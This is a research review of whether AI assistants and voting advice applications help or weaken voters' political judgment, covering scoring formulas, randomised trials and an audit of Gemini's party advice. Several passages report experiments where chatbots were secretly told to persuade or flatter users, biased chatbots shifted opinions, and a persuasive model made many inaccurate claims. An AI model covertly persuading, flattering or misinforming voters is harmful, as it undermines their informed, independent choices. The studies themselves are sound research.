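Studies of experienced workers cannot show how people who never learned the skill will fare. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings about hand-flying assume the pilots mastered it first, and that a change in training could invalidate them. Trainee doctors are a closer match. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* raised the possibility that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI was taken away.

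The seven less experienced doctors in Norway provide a small test of this idea. With AI, they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5 percent of colonoscopies, up from 31.9 percent. After they stopped using it, they were no better than at the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, although about 17 months had passed on average. They may have learned less because the AI pointed out polyps for them. But all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and earlier research suggests that trainees' detection stops improving after about 300. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer in the final phase. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group of trainees who had never used AI, so it can't distinguish never-skilling from an ordinary plateau.

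The Turkish school trial provides better evidence of never-skilling. Students who used the plain chatbot learned less, but those who used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, did not. Young citizens may therefore fail to develop political judgment if they mostly ask for conclusions, but not necessarily if they ask for explanations. Young voters also rely heavily on social media, and those who ask an assistant instead of scrolling may get more practice at comparing arguments.

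Researchers could study this by randomly assigning some classes of 16-year-olds to use assistants in lessons about politics, and testing all the students without AI before and after their first election. Comparing today's first-time voters with those of 2020 would be quicker, but it would have the same weakness as the Polish study, because much else in young people's lives has changed since then.

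## Twenty years of voting advice applications

Political scientists have already run trials like these with an older aid, the voting advice application (VAA), a website that matches voters with parties. The Dutch StemWijzer went online in 1998 and had about 6,500 users, according to *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026). Millions of people now use a VAA before an election, and researchers have randomly assigned voters to use one during real campaigns.

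### From statements to a ranking

The designers of a VAA first draw up a list of policy statements, for example that the state should give more support to the unemployed. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) runs Germany's best-known VAA, the Wahl-O-Mat. According to bpb, 36 people worked on the 2025 edition, including academics, civic educators and young voters. They chose the final 38 statements only after the parties had sent in their answers, which let them pick statements on which the parties actually disagreed.

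The designers then record where each party stands. In the Wahl-O-Mat, the parties answer for themselves and give their reasons. Other VAAs have experts judge each party's position. Parties can slant their answers to attract users, and experts can misread a party. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss platform Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, positions and scoring substantially changed the recommendations.

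Users respond to the same statements, so they have to take positions on a series of issues before they see any advice. A voter who asks an assistant which party to support can skip this work.

The Wahl-O-Mat's published calculation model, bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), gives a party two points on a statement if its answer matches the user's, one if the answers are close and none if they are opposed. Users can mark a statement as important, which doubles its weight. A party with 44 of 78 possible points scores 56.4 percent.

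Smartvote (2026) instead measures the distance between answers. It scores "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Suppose a voter says yes to four questions and a candidate answers no, rather no, rather yes and yes. The differences are 100, 75, 25 and 0, which add up to 200 out of a possible 400. The two are 50 percent apart, so Smartvote reports 50 percent agreement.

### A sum that users can check

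Researchers use a general version of this calculation to measure congruence between voters and parties:

congruence with party *j* = −Σ *w*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢⱼ|

Here *x*ᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is party *j*'s position on it, and *w*ᵢ is the importance the voter gives it. Perfect agreement scores zero, and every disagreement lowers the score, with a larger drop for issues the voter considers more important. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) applied the formula to a German survey on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change. Respondents gave their position on each issue from 1 to 11 and its importance from 1 to 5.

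The table shows a made-up voter and two made-up parties on those scales, with each party's distance from the voter in brackets.

| | Tax and services | Immigration | Climate | Congruence, equal weights | Congruence, tax counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 8 | 4 | 3 | | |
| Party A | 6 (2) | 5 (1) | 4 (1) | −4 | −12 |
| Party B | 8 (0) | 7 (3) | 6 (3) | −6 | −6 |

With equal weights, party A is closer to the voter. If tax matters five times as much to the voter as each of the other two issues, party A's gap of 2 on tax counts as 10, and party B is much closer, even though neither the voter's nor the parties' positions have changed.

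If tax has weight *w* and the other issues have weight 1, party A scores −(2*w* + 2) and party B scores −6, so the advice changes from A to B once *w* is greater than 2. A VAA that let users double a weight but go no higher, as the Wahl-O-Mat does, would show this voter a tie however strongly she felt about tax. Because the rule is public, she can work this out and allow for it.

Researchers can check a voting advice application's arithmetic, which few users will ever do. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) audited the Kandidattest, a Danish application that matches voters with individual candidates on 29 questions. The media outlet Altinget runs it with Denmark's public broadcaster. The Kandidattest's formula places "agree" one step from "strongly agree" and two steps from "disagree", but nobody knows whether voters see the distances that way.

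Knudsen and colleagues therefore changed the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" and reran the matching for 10,000 simulated voters, repeating this 100 times. When they doubled the gap, an extreme test that puts "agree" as far from "strongly agree" as from "disagree", 21.9 percent of the voters got a different top party. When they made the gap a quarter smaller, about 9 percent did. Altinget keeps no record of users' answers, so the researchers created their voters by altering real candidates' answers, and the exact percentages might differ for real people.

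Knudsen and colleagues could conduct the audit because they knew the formula and had the candidates' answers. Atkinson and Saproza point out that VAAs nearly always publish their method, whereas nobody can fully explain why an assistant recommended a particular party. VAAs therefore meet Lupia and McCubbins's verification condition better than assistants do, provided that somebody checks them.

### Who uses them

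By 2023, voters were using StemWijzer more than 9 million times in a campaign, and the Wahl-O-Mat was used about 26 million times before the 2025 German election. These totals overstate the number of people, since anyone can retake the test to see how a different answer changes the result. Garzia and colleagues report that organisations in more than 80 countries have launched at least one voting advice application.

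Surveys give a better idea of how many voters use these applications, though they disagree. Knudsen and colleagues cite a comparison of 15 democracies in which use ranged from 20 percent of voters in Switzerland to 68 percent in Finland, both in 2023. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, by Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, uses other survey data to put recent use in Finland at about one voter in three. Even the lower figures are well above the 8 percent of American adults who told Pew in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for election information.

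In Denmark, 62 percent of eligible voters used a VAA before the 2022 election, and in a separate study 45 percent of Danish users said they had followed the advice. Multiplying the two figures suggests that roughly 28 percent of the electorate followed a VAA's advice. In the hypothetical electorate of 1,001 voters, a single adviser's mistakes began to decide elections when a third of that share followed it.

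The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because Danes could choose among several VAAs, and each one matches people with different opinions to different parties, so the people who follow its advice do not vote as a bloc. A flaw in the formula could still push many of them in the same direction. In the Danish audit, shrinking the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" gave Alternativet, a green party, up to 19.6 percent more top matches.

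The most frequent users of VAAs are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the tools mostly reach people who need them least. Highly educated users often take the test to confirm a choice they have already made, according to research reviewed in *Low Education, Low Impact?* (Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall, 2025). In the paper's own analysis of Wahl-O-Mat users before the 2021 German election, people with less education reported learning more about where parties stood and how they differed. Those who reported learning were also more likely to say that the VAA had influenced their vote. But people who feel a tool influenced them may simply be more inclined to say it taught them something.

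### Effects on turnout and votes

Because VAA users are already more interested in politics, comparing them with other voters overstates the effects of VAAs. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* pooled 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries and also analyzed the experiments separately. It expressed the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between users and non-users. The brackets give the 95 percent confidence intervals.

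| Outcome | All studies | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in the election | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's choice of party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

Suppose that 75 percent of non-users vote, so their odds of voting are 3 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.87 would raise turnout among users to about 85 percent, which is implausibly large for a website that people typically use for a few minutes. An odds ratio of 1.24 would raise it to about 79 percent, and the interval for the experiments includes no effect. But there were only five experimental estimates for each outcome.

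Most of these experiments probably understate the effect of using a VAA. Researchers usually invite a random half of their participants to use one, but some people ignore the invitation and others find a VAA on their own. Germann and colleagues cite a German trial in which 65 percent of the invited group and 29 percent of the comparison group used one. In a Swiss trial the shares were 83 and 69 percent. If using a VAA made people 10 percentage points more likely to vote, turnout in the two groups would have differed by only 3.6 points in the German trial and 1.4 points in the Swiss one, differences that a small trial would not detect.

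Counting how many people change parties can also hide an effect. A VAA may persuade some voters to stay with their party by showing them it is their best match, and persuade others to leave by showing them that another party matches them better. The total number of people who switch may then stay the same.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Frese, Hix and Lachat, 2025) addressed the problem of small samples by studying 6,501 participants in Germany, France and Italy during the 2024 European Parliament elections. Inviting people to use a VAA had no detectable effect on whether they voted or switched parties. About 18 percent switched in both groups.

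Frese and colleagues then used the VAA's records to examine which parties people chose. They compared parties that barely came first in a user's ranking with parties that barely missed first place. Coming first made a party 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to get that user's vote. They found no such jump in the comparison group, or at other points on the scale, where they expected none.

They concluded that VAAs help people make better-informed choices. The same result also suggests that some users simply follow the ranking. A user who agrees with one party on 71 percent of the questions and with another on 70 percent is about equally close to both, and would see this if she studied the results. She loses little by picking the top party, since both suit her. But as the Danish audit found, a scoring decision she never saw may have put that party on top.

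Germann and colleagues solved the problem of ignored invitations in their trial during the 2024 British election. They sent half of their 3,350 participants to a VAA covering 25 issues and required a code from its results page to finish the survey and get paid. In that half, 99.7 percent completed the VAA. The other half answered the same 25 questions without seeing any advice, so the researchers knew which party the VAA would have recommended to each person.

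Immediately afterwards, users were 3.7 percentage points more likely than non-users to say they would vote for their top-ranked party. By the election the difference had fallen to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The VAA did influence people who had been undecided beforehand, making them 6.7 points more likely to vote for their top-ranked party. It had practically no effect on people who had already decided, and there was again no sign of an effect on turnout.

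Some people in the British trial voted tactically for a party other than the one they preferred. When Germann and colleagues counted these people's preferred party instead, the average effect after the election rose to 3 points and became statistically significant. VAAs may therefore influence more votes in countries with proportional representation, where voters have less reason to vote tactically.

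The participants were paid members of an online panel and may have read the advice more carefully than most people would. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 visitors to the public version of the same VAA, people also became more favorable toward the party it ranked first, but by only about half as much.

### What users learn

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four studies of whether VAAs teach people where parties stand. The average correlation between using a VAA and knowing parties' positions was 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in knowledge that other factors leave unexplained.

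One of the four, *Do online voter guides empower citizens?* (2020), was an experiment that followed more than 1,000 Germans during the 2017 campaign. It found that a VAA increased their knowledge of parties' positions but did not change whether or how they voted. *Young and Politicised*, an experiment with Belgian university students in 2019, found no effect on knowledge.

Three newer trials also seem to contradict one another: the European trial, the British trial, and one in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. For the Flemish trial, reported in *Voting Advice Application Use Increases Party Position Knowledge*, Matthieu, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested 2,291 people aged 16 to 30 shortly before the June 2024 elections. Some used a general VAA, some used a version for young people, and the rest used neither.

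| Trial | What counted as knowledge | Share who used the VAA | When researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frese and colleagues | Short quizzes about parties and EU policies | About 40% of those invited | Several weeks later | No detectable gain |
| Germann and colleagues | Rating how close each party is on the issues, from 0 to 10 | 99.7% | At once, three days later, and after the election | Top-ranked party rated 1.2, then 0.6, then 0.4 points closer |
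| Matthieu and colleagues | Saying whether seven parties back or oppose six proposals | Everyone analysed in the VAA groups | At once | General version: no gain. Youth version: 30% correct, against 28% without a VAA |

Some of the disagreement comes from how many people used the VAA. Frese and colleagues' trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between the groups. But only about 40 percent of the invited group used the VAA, so those who did would have had to gain about 0.25 standard deviations on average to produce that difference. The trial could easily have missed a smaller gain.

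Forgetting must also play a part. In Britain, two-thirds of the initial effect on how close people felt to their top-ranked party disappeared within about two weeks, so a quiz given after several weeks would detect little of whatever people had learned.

But neither explanation accounts for the general VAA in Flanders, which had no measurable effect on people who had only just finished using it. How the researchers defined knowledge probably matters more. A typical VAA ends by showing users a ranked list of parties. To find a party's position on a particular issue, they have to look further, and Germann and colleagues note that many never do. They may well remember which party came first and little else.

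That memory is enough to do well on the British measure, because Germann and colleagues counted it as a gain in knowledge when people's ratings moved toward the VAA's own ranking. Somebody who remembered only the name at the top and none of the policies would show the gain, as would somebody who believed a faulty ranking. The British result is good evidence that people take in the advice and remember some of it, but it provides little evidence about whether they could explain it.

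The Flemish test was more demanding, and the youth version raised scores only slightly, from 28 to 30 percent correct. Each person gave 42 answers, so the rise amounts to less than one extra correct answer. On the three proposals that had appeared in the youth version, the share of correct answers rose more, from 19 to 22 percent.

More people also dropped out of the groups that had to use a VAA. The researchers analysed 951 of the 1,485 people assigned to those groups, compared with 1,340 of the 1,566 in the comparison group. People willing to complete the extra task might have known more to begin with. But the two VAA groups were about the same size in the end and only one of them did better, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

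The youth version explained the current law, defined difficult terms and gave arguments for and against each proposal. The general version also offered information, in plain text that users had to open. The youth version had more statements about young people's lives, such as the rules for student jobs, and it looked like a popular Instagram news page. Matthieu and colleagues cannot tell which of these features helped. If it was the explanations and arguments, the result would fit the advantage of hints over answers in the Turkish school trial. If it was the livelier design, the comparison would not hold. (Some newer VAAs include a chatbot that explains the statements.)

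Another experiment with the same group of young people tested something closer to a transferable skill. Jacobs, Matthieu and Walgrave (2026), in *Vote advice applications increase young users' ideological knowledge*, described an invented party and asked people to place it on the left or the right, separately for economic and cultural policy. Nobody could answer by remembering the VAA's results, and neither VAA had used the words "left" or "right".

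People who had used the youth version placed the party correctly 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for those who had used no VAA. The general version again made no significant difference. The evidence for the youth version's effect is thin, because the difference was significant in a one-sided test but would have been borderline in the usual two-sided test. Still, people who had used the youth version did slightly better on an unfamiliar problem without it, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants did worse on new reading questions after losing their AI assistant.

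### Following advice without learning

Together, the trials suggest that people can act on good advice while learning very little from it. In Frese and colleagues' study, users favored the party at the top of their list, but the VAA did not detectably improve their quiz scores. Undecided voters in Britain used the ranking as a shortcut, much as Californians had used the insurance industry's position. By Lupia's standard, their votes may have been competent if the ranking was sound, but they would probably need the VAA again at the next election.

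None of these studies found that using a VAA made people less competent. The closest result came from a Dutch study in the meta-analysis, where VAA users knew slightly less about parties' positions than comparable non-users (a correlation of −0.04). That study did not randomly assign people to use a VAA, so the difference may have existed beforehand.

However, these studies were designed to test whether a VAA helps during a single campaign. Their knowledge tests would have revealed a sudden drop, but they could not have detected a gradual loss of competence in people who consult a VAA at every election for 20 years and never learn to compare the parties themselves. Germann and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study whether the effects last until the next election.

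To find out, researchers would need to test people before they first used a VAA and again several elections later, without one. The tests would have to include issues that no VAA had covered and measure how much effort people put into finding the parties' positions. The young Flemings would have been good candidates, because 68 percent of them were about to vote for the first time. But both VAAs opened to the public the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison group could use them too. In countries where most voters already use VAAs, researchers would struggle to keep a comparison group away from them for years.

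Even if such a study found no harm, it would not show that assistants are harmless. A voter uses a VAA for a few minutes every few years and has to give her own opinion on dozens of issues before it advises her. She can consult an assistant every day, on any subject, without first deciding what she thinks. A VAA also needs parties or candidates to rank, so it could have matched a Boulder City resident with a candidate for mayor but not told her how to vote on the data center question.

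## Experiments with assistants on political questions

An assistant will answer the data center question that a VAA could not. Researchers have begun to test what people learn from such answers and whether the answers change their opinions. Nearly all of this work looks at people using assistants to find facts and get explanations, which are the lighter kinds of delegation.

### Chatbots and search engines in Britain

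Besides surveying voters, the UK AI Security Institute ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 participants to rate statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each topic had eight true statements and eight false ones. For example, one true statement was that a British prison place costs about as much as a place at Eton College, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years.

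Each participant then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, and rated the statements again. The researchers assigned 584 people to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 to an ordinary search engine. Because everyone also rated two topics they had not researched, the researchers could separate learning from the effect of seeing the same statements twice:

learning = (change for true − change for false) on researched topics − (change for true − change for false) on the other topics

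People learned something with either tool, but about 20 minutes of research changed their beliefs very little. The estimate of learning was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. Both figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not points on the seven-point scale. On that scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points, respectively.

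Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Their estimate falls within that range, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Given the average effect of 0.26, chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about a third less to 50 percent more than search did. The trial found no sign that one tool was better, but it was not precise enough to prove that they were equally effective.

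Some of the statements were also questionable. The researchers marked as true the claim that renewables provide 50 percent of the UK's energy, which is roughly right for electricity but far too high for energy as a whole. A chatbot or website that explained the difference would have lowered a participant's score.

Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users, a saving that the researchers put at 6 to 10 percent. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter, cut his research from 20 hours to one. The saving in the trial was probably so much smaller because the researchers had told everyone to study the topic. They measured what people learn when they study, but a voter with an assistant may decide not to study at all.

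Matching a search engine is also a fairly modest standard. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people tend to search in ways that reflect what they already believe, and that both Google and ChatGPT can reinforce those beliefs by answering only the narrow question asked. A Boulder City resident who types "data center water problems" will read about water problems whichever tool she uses. Chatbots and search engines have also become more alike since the trial, in which the chatbots generally could not search the web.

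### Chatbots told to argue or flatter

In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden instructions. They told one version to persuade the user of a particular view. They gave the other a list of the user's opinions and told it to be as deferential as possible, treating the user as an expert. Neither version affected belief in true and false statements differently from GPT-4o without special instructions (estimated difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

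This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because neither version's instructions gave it a reason to misstate facts. The persuasive version was told to use only true information and logical arguments. It might give a one-sided case for shorter prison sentences, but it had no reason to mislead people into believing that the prison population had tripled. The flattering version had to agree with people's opinions, but it could praise someone's views on immigration and still give the correct number of arrivals.

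The researchers also asked about opinions and again found no difference, but their method could easily have missed one. They chose at random which side the persuasive version would argue. If it moved everyone half a point toward its side, half the participants would move in one direction and half in the other, so the average would not change. The statistical model they describe does not include which side the chatbot argued, so it could not detect this effect.

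Their measure of extremism was similarly limited. It counted only people whose opinions crossed the middle of the scale, but flattery would be more likely to push someone further toward the side she was already on, such as from 5 to 7. The trials are therefore decent evidence that a chatbot restricted to the truth does not mislead people about facts, but weak evidence about whether it can change or harden their opinions.

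### Who learns from a chatbot

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative American survey experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or nothing. ChatGPT users learned more than people without any help and felt confident about what they had learned, but they learned about as much as Google users and were about as confident. The only advantage over Google was that people who had engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better.

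That seems to contradict Melumad and Yun, but their participants had to write advice, which requires selecting and connecting ideas. People can understand an explanation well and still struggle to come up with their own.

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala quizzed participants in the United States and India about a party's record on an issue such as air quality, then gave them either a list of news articles or a chatbot that discussed the articles with them. The articles came from Google News or from a news search by ChatGPT. Chatbot users gained roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more knowledge than people who got the Google list. A list of articles found by ChatGPT gave no significant advantage, so the gain came from the conversation, not the choice of articles.

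The researchers had instructed the chatbot, Arthos, to act as a tutor rather than an ordinary assistant, explaining one idea at a time, asking open-ended questions and leaving the user to work out the answers. They had also given it the quiz questions, so it could steer people toward what the second quiz would cover. Some of that was trivia, such as when four environmental groups endorsed Joe Biden's re-election. By Lupia's standard, few voters would need to know this to cast a competent vote. Chatbots had saved time in the British trial, but here their users spent considerably more time on the task than people with a list, so extra effort may partly explain why they learned more.

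Women benefited more than men. The table shows the gains in knowledge in standard deviations, relative to women who received the Google list and adjusted for characteristics such as age and income.

| What participants received | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| List of articles from Google News | 0 | 0.22 |
| List of articles found by ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Chatbot with articles found by ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.53 |
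| Chatbot with articles from Google News | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Men gained somewhat more than women with the Google list, though the difference could be due to chance. Women gained more in the other three groups. Despite the paper's title, these results suggest that chatbots would narrow a gap in knowledge if women started out behind.

It is harder to tell whether the chatbots affected people's ability to recognise misinformation. *The News with ChatGPT*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that women and non-binary participants gained more knowledge but lost more of this ability. But in Jaidka and Furniturewala's results, women's scores on the misinformation measure hardly changed and men's fell. The researchers also call the measure "susceptibility" in one place and "discernment" in another, so a lower score could mean either an improvement or a decline.

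### Confidence without knowledge

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with the chatbot Arthos. They measured users' knowledge and confidence before and after each conversation, and the share of the chatbot's text that was explanation. They used words that users typed, such as "realize", "because" and "perhaps", to estimate how much the users were thinking.

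People became more confident when the chatbot explained more. Part of the increase was associated with signs of reflection in their own messages, but the rest was not, so explanations may have made some users more confident without prompting them to think.

Knowledge followed a different pattern. Overall, more explanation did not go with significantly more or less learning. Furniturewala and colleagues found only an indirect link, through users' mental engagement, and concluded that explanations help people learn by keeping them engaged. The direction of the link makes that conclusion doubtful. An indirect effect is the product of two steps:

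indirect effect = (explanation → engagement) × (engagement → knowledge)

The product was negative, so one of the two steps must have been negative. People may have thought less when the chatbot explained more, which would fit the worry about delegation. Or people who typed more of these words may have learned less, possibly because they were confused. Either way, richer explanations did not help people learn by making them think harder.

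Counting words is a crude way to measure thought, since it treats a reply like "I think so" as reflection. Furniturewala and colleagues also describe their results as associations, because they did not control how much the chatbot explained. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, explain why this matters even in a randomised experiment. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll makes it worse, so two people in the same experimental group have very different conversations because of who they are. Researchers can therefore use random assignment to measure the effect of giving people a certain chatbot, but not the effect of what they and the chatbot then say.

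The same problem would arise in a study comparing voters who asked an assistant for recommendations with voters who asked it for arguments. Researchers would have to vary the help the assistant gives, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey.

Still, gaining confidence without gaining knowledge resembles the overconfidence of the Turkish students who had practised with a chatbot. A voter who feels well informed is less likely to look for a second source, so misplaced confidence could make her worse at judging when to doubt, even if she has learned nothing false.

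### Opinions that shift along the way

A voter who asks for facts can also come away with a different opinion. The largest experiments on this subject studied models instructed to change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told 19 language models to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A 200-word message written by the same model moved them by about 6 points.

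The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the participant's moral values, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, that is about one every 20 seconds, faster than anyone could check them. Only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

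Dense, factual answers changed the most minds, and they are also what a conscientious voter would ask for. But they contained errors, which is a problem for anyone who judges an assistant by how informative it seems. Although users still have to deal with these errors, they were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

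Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) notes that few people may be willing to hold long political conversations, so the effects may be smaller outside an experiment. People who consult an assistant about their vote have chosen to start a political conversation, but the assistant is not usually instructed to persuade them.

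Researchers at Yale and Rutgers tested whether a model could influence people without such instructions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests demanding courses on the history of minorities. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, with no political slant. All the accounts were accurate. Afterwards, participants gave opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

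Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's standard account averaged 3.57. This difference was small (0.14 standard deviations) and was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Readers of an account that GPT-4o was asked to slant liberal averaged 3.67, so the standard account moved opinions about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the slanted one did. The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can leave readers with slightly different political opinions, but not which account was closer to neutral, because Wikipedia's editors also decide what to emphasize.

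A reader has almost no way to notice this kind of influence. She can check every sentence in a summary and find no mistake.

Conversation can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which people used a chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The researchers did not tell participants that some of the chatbots were politically biased. People who talked to a biased chatbot were more likely to shift toward its side than people who talked to a neutral one.

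### Why the British null result and the persuasion results can both be true

Chatbots can change minds, but in the British trial they did no better or worse than search. Much of the explanation is that the studies measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues mainly tested whether people believed true statements and rejected false ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a policy. Learning the correct cost of a prison place can make someone more or less favorable to prison, depending on which other facts come with it.

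The comparison groups also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation. In the British trial, the comparison group read about the same topics on the web, which can also change opinions. Participants became more progressive on the topics they researched, to a similar extent whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. A trial that compares two sources of influence can find no difference between them even when both have an effect.

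Familiarity probably also matters. Most British adults have heard arguments about immigration and climate change for years, so a few more facts are unlikely to change their views much. The Yale researchers deliberately chose events that few people knew about. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, as saying they would probably have found nothing if they had used well-known events such as the September 11 attacks. Hackenburg and colleagues did change opinions on a broad range of issues, but their models were arguing for one side.

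This suggests that an assistant's framing affects voters most in local contests that get little coverage, for which some voters already rely on chatbots. Even there, one neutral request is likely to have only a small effect. Karell suggested that small effects might add up over many uses but said this would need further research.

### Beliefs minutes later, judgment months later

The worry about delegation concerns people's unaided judgment after months or years of reliance, but these experiments measured something much more immediate.

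| Experiment | Comparison | What researchers measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Web search | Belief in true and false statements | Right after the research |
| Jaidka and Furniturewala | A list of news articles | Answers to a quiz, confidence | Right after the conversation |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia | Opinions on related issues | Right after reading |
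| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | Agreement with a policy position | One month later |

None of these experiments followed for several weeks people who regularly use an assistant for politics, and none tested how well people reasoned about a new political question afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* acknowledges that its participants used the chatbots in short sessions and leaves long-term effects to future research. The month-long headline study by Rani and colleagues comes somewhat closer, but it had no comparison group.

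Even the knowledge gains may not last. VAA users in Britain forgot much of what they had learned within weeks, and the gains from researching prisons or immigration for 20 minutes were small. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month but asked only for their opinions. A participant might have kept an opinion and forgotten the arguments for it, which would make the opinion hard to defend, or to revise when circumstances changed.

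The choice of comparison also limits the studies. A search engine is itself an aid, so a tie between chatbots and search does not show whether either one weakens a skill that people would develop by working unaided. Taylor and Richey included a group without help, but those people had no source from which to learn about crime or vaccines, so their lower scores reflect missing information rather than a lack of practice.

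Researchers could narrow the gap with little extra work by ending a trial like Luettgau and colleagues' with a test on an unfamiliar ballot measure, which everyone would take without either tool. The British trial had more than 550 people in each group, enough to detect an effect as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' improved fractions experiment. But a single session could not show whether lower scores reflected a lasting loss of skill or a temporary drop in effort.

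## Tests of the voting advice that assistants give

Researchers audit an assistant by giving it a fixed set of questions or voter profiles and comparing its answers with a benchmark, such as an election office's website or a voting advice application. Unlike the experiments described so far, which tested people who had used an assistant, audits involve no voters, so researchers can collect thousands of answers cheaply. They can learn how good the advice is, but not whether anyone would follow it or how relying on it for years would affect a person's judgment.

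### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza did the most detailed audit of recommendations, using a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views and priorities of 6,022 voters on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and told it to name the one party each should vote for.

They judged the advice by congruence, taking the parties' positions from political scientists in the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Two differences show how good a recommendation was:

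congruence gained = congruence with the recommended party − congruence with the party the person voted for

congruence missed = congruence with the closest party − congruence with the recommended party

The made-up voter from the section on voting advice applications scored −4 with party A and −6 with party B when all issues counted equally. If she had voted for B and the assistant recommended A, she would gain 2 points and miss none. If she had voted for A and the assistant recommended B, she would lose 2 points and miss 2.

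For just over 50 percent of the Germans, Gemini chose a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third and one further away for about 12 percent. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on the 11-point scale on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini picked the closest party, which Atkinson and Saproza call the expert model's choice, for just under 70 percent of voters.

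The comparison with the actual vote favors the assistant because it considers only three issues. A voter who chose a party for its candidate for chancellor, its pension policy or its chance of entering government counts as having chosen badly if another party was closer on those three issues. The expert model picks the closest party by definition, so it can never do worse than the actual vote on this measure. Matching the expert model is a harder test, and Gemini's advice did not match it for almost a third of voters.

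After accounting for which party people had voted for, the predicted gain was 43 percent higher for those with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 percent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Congruence missed did not vary significantly with interest or education, so the advice was about equally good at all levels of both. The least interested gained more because their own votes had matched their stated views less well.

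Perhaps these voters did not know where the parties stood, in which case an assistant could help them. But people with little interest in politics may also answer survey questions carelessly. A careless answer on immigration would make a person's vote look mistaken and Gemini's advice look good, since Gemini worked from the same answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later and keep only those who gave stable answers.

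### Too many votes for one party

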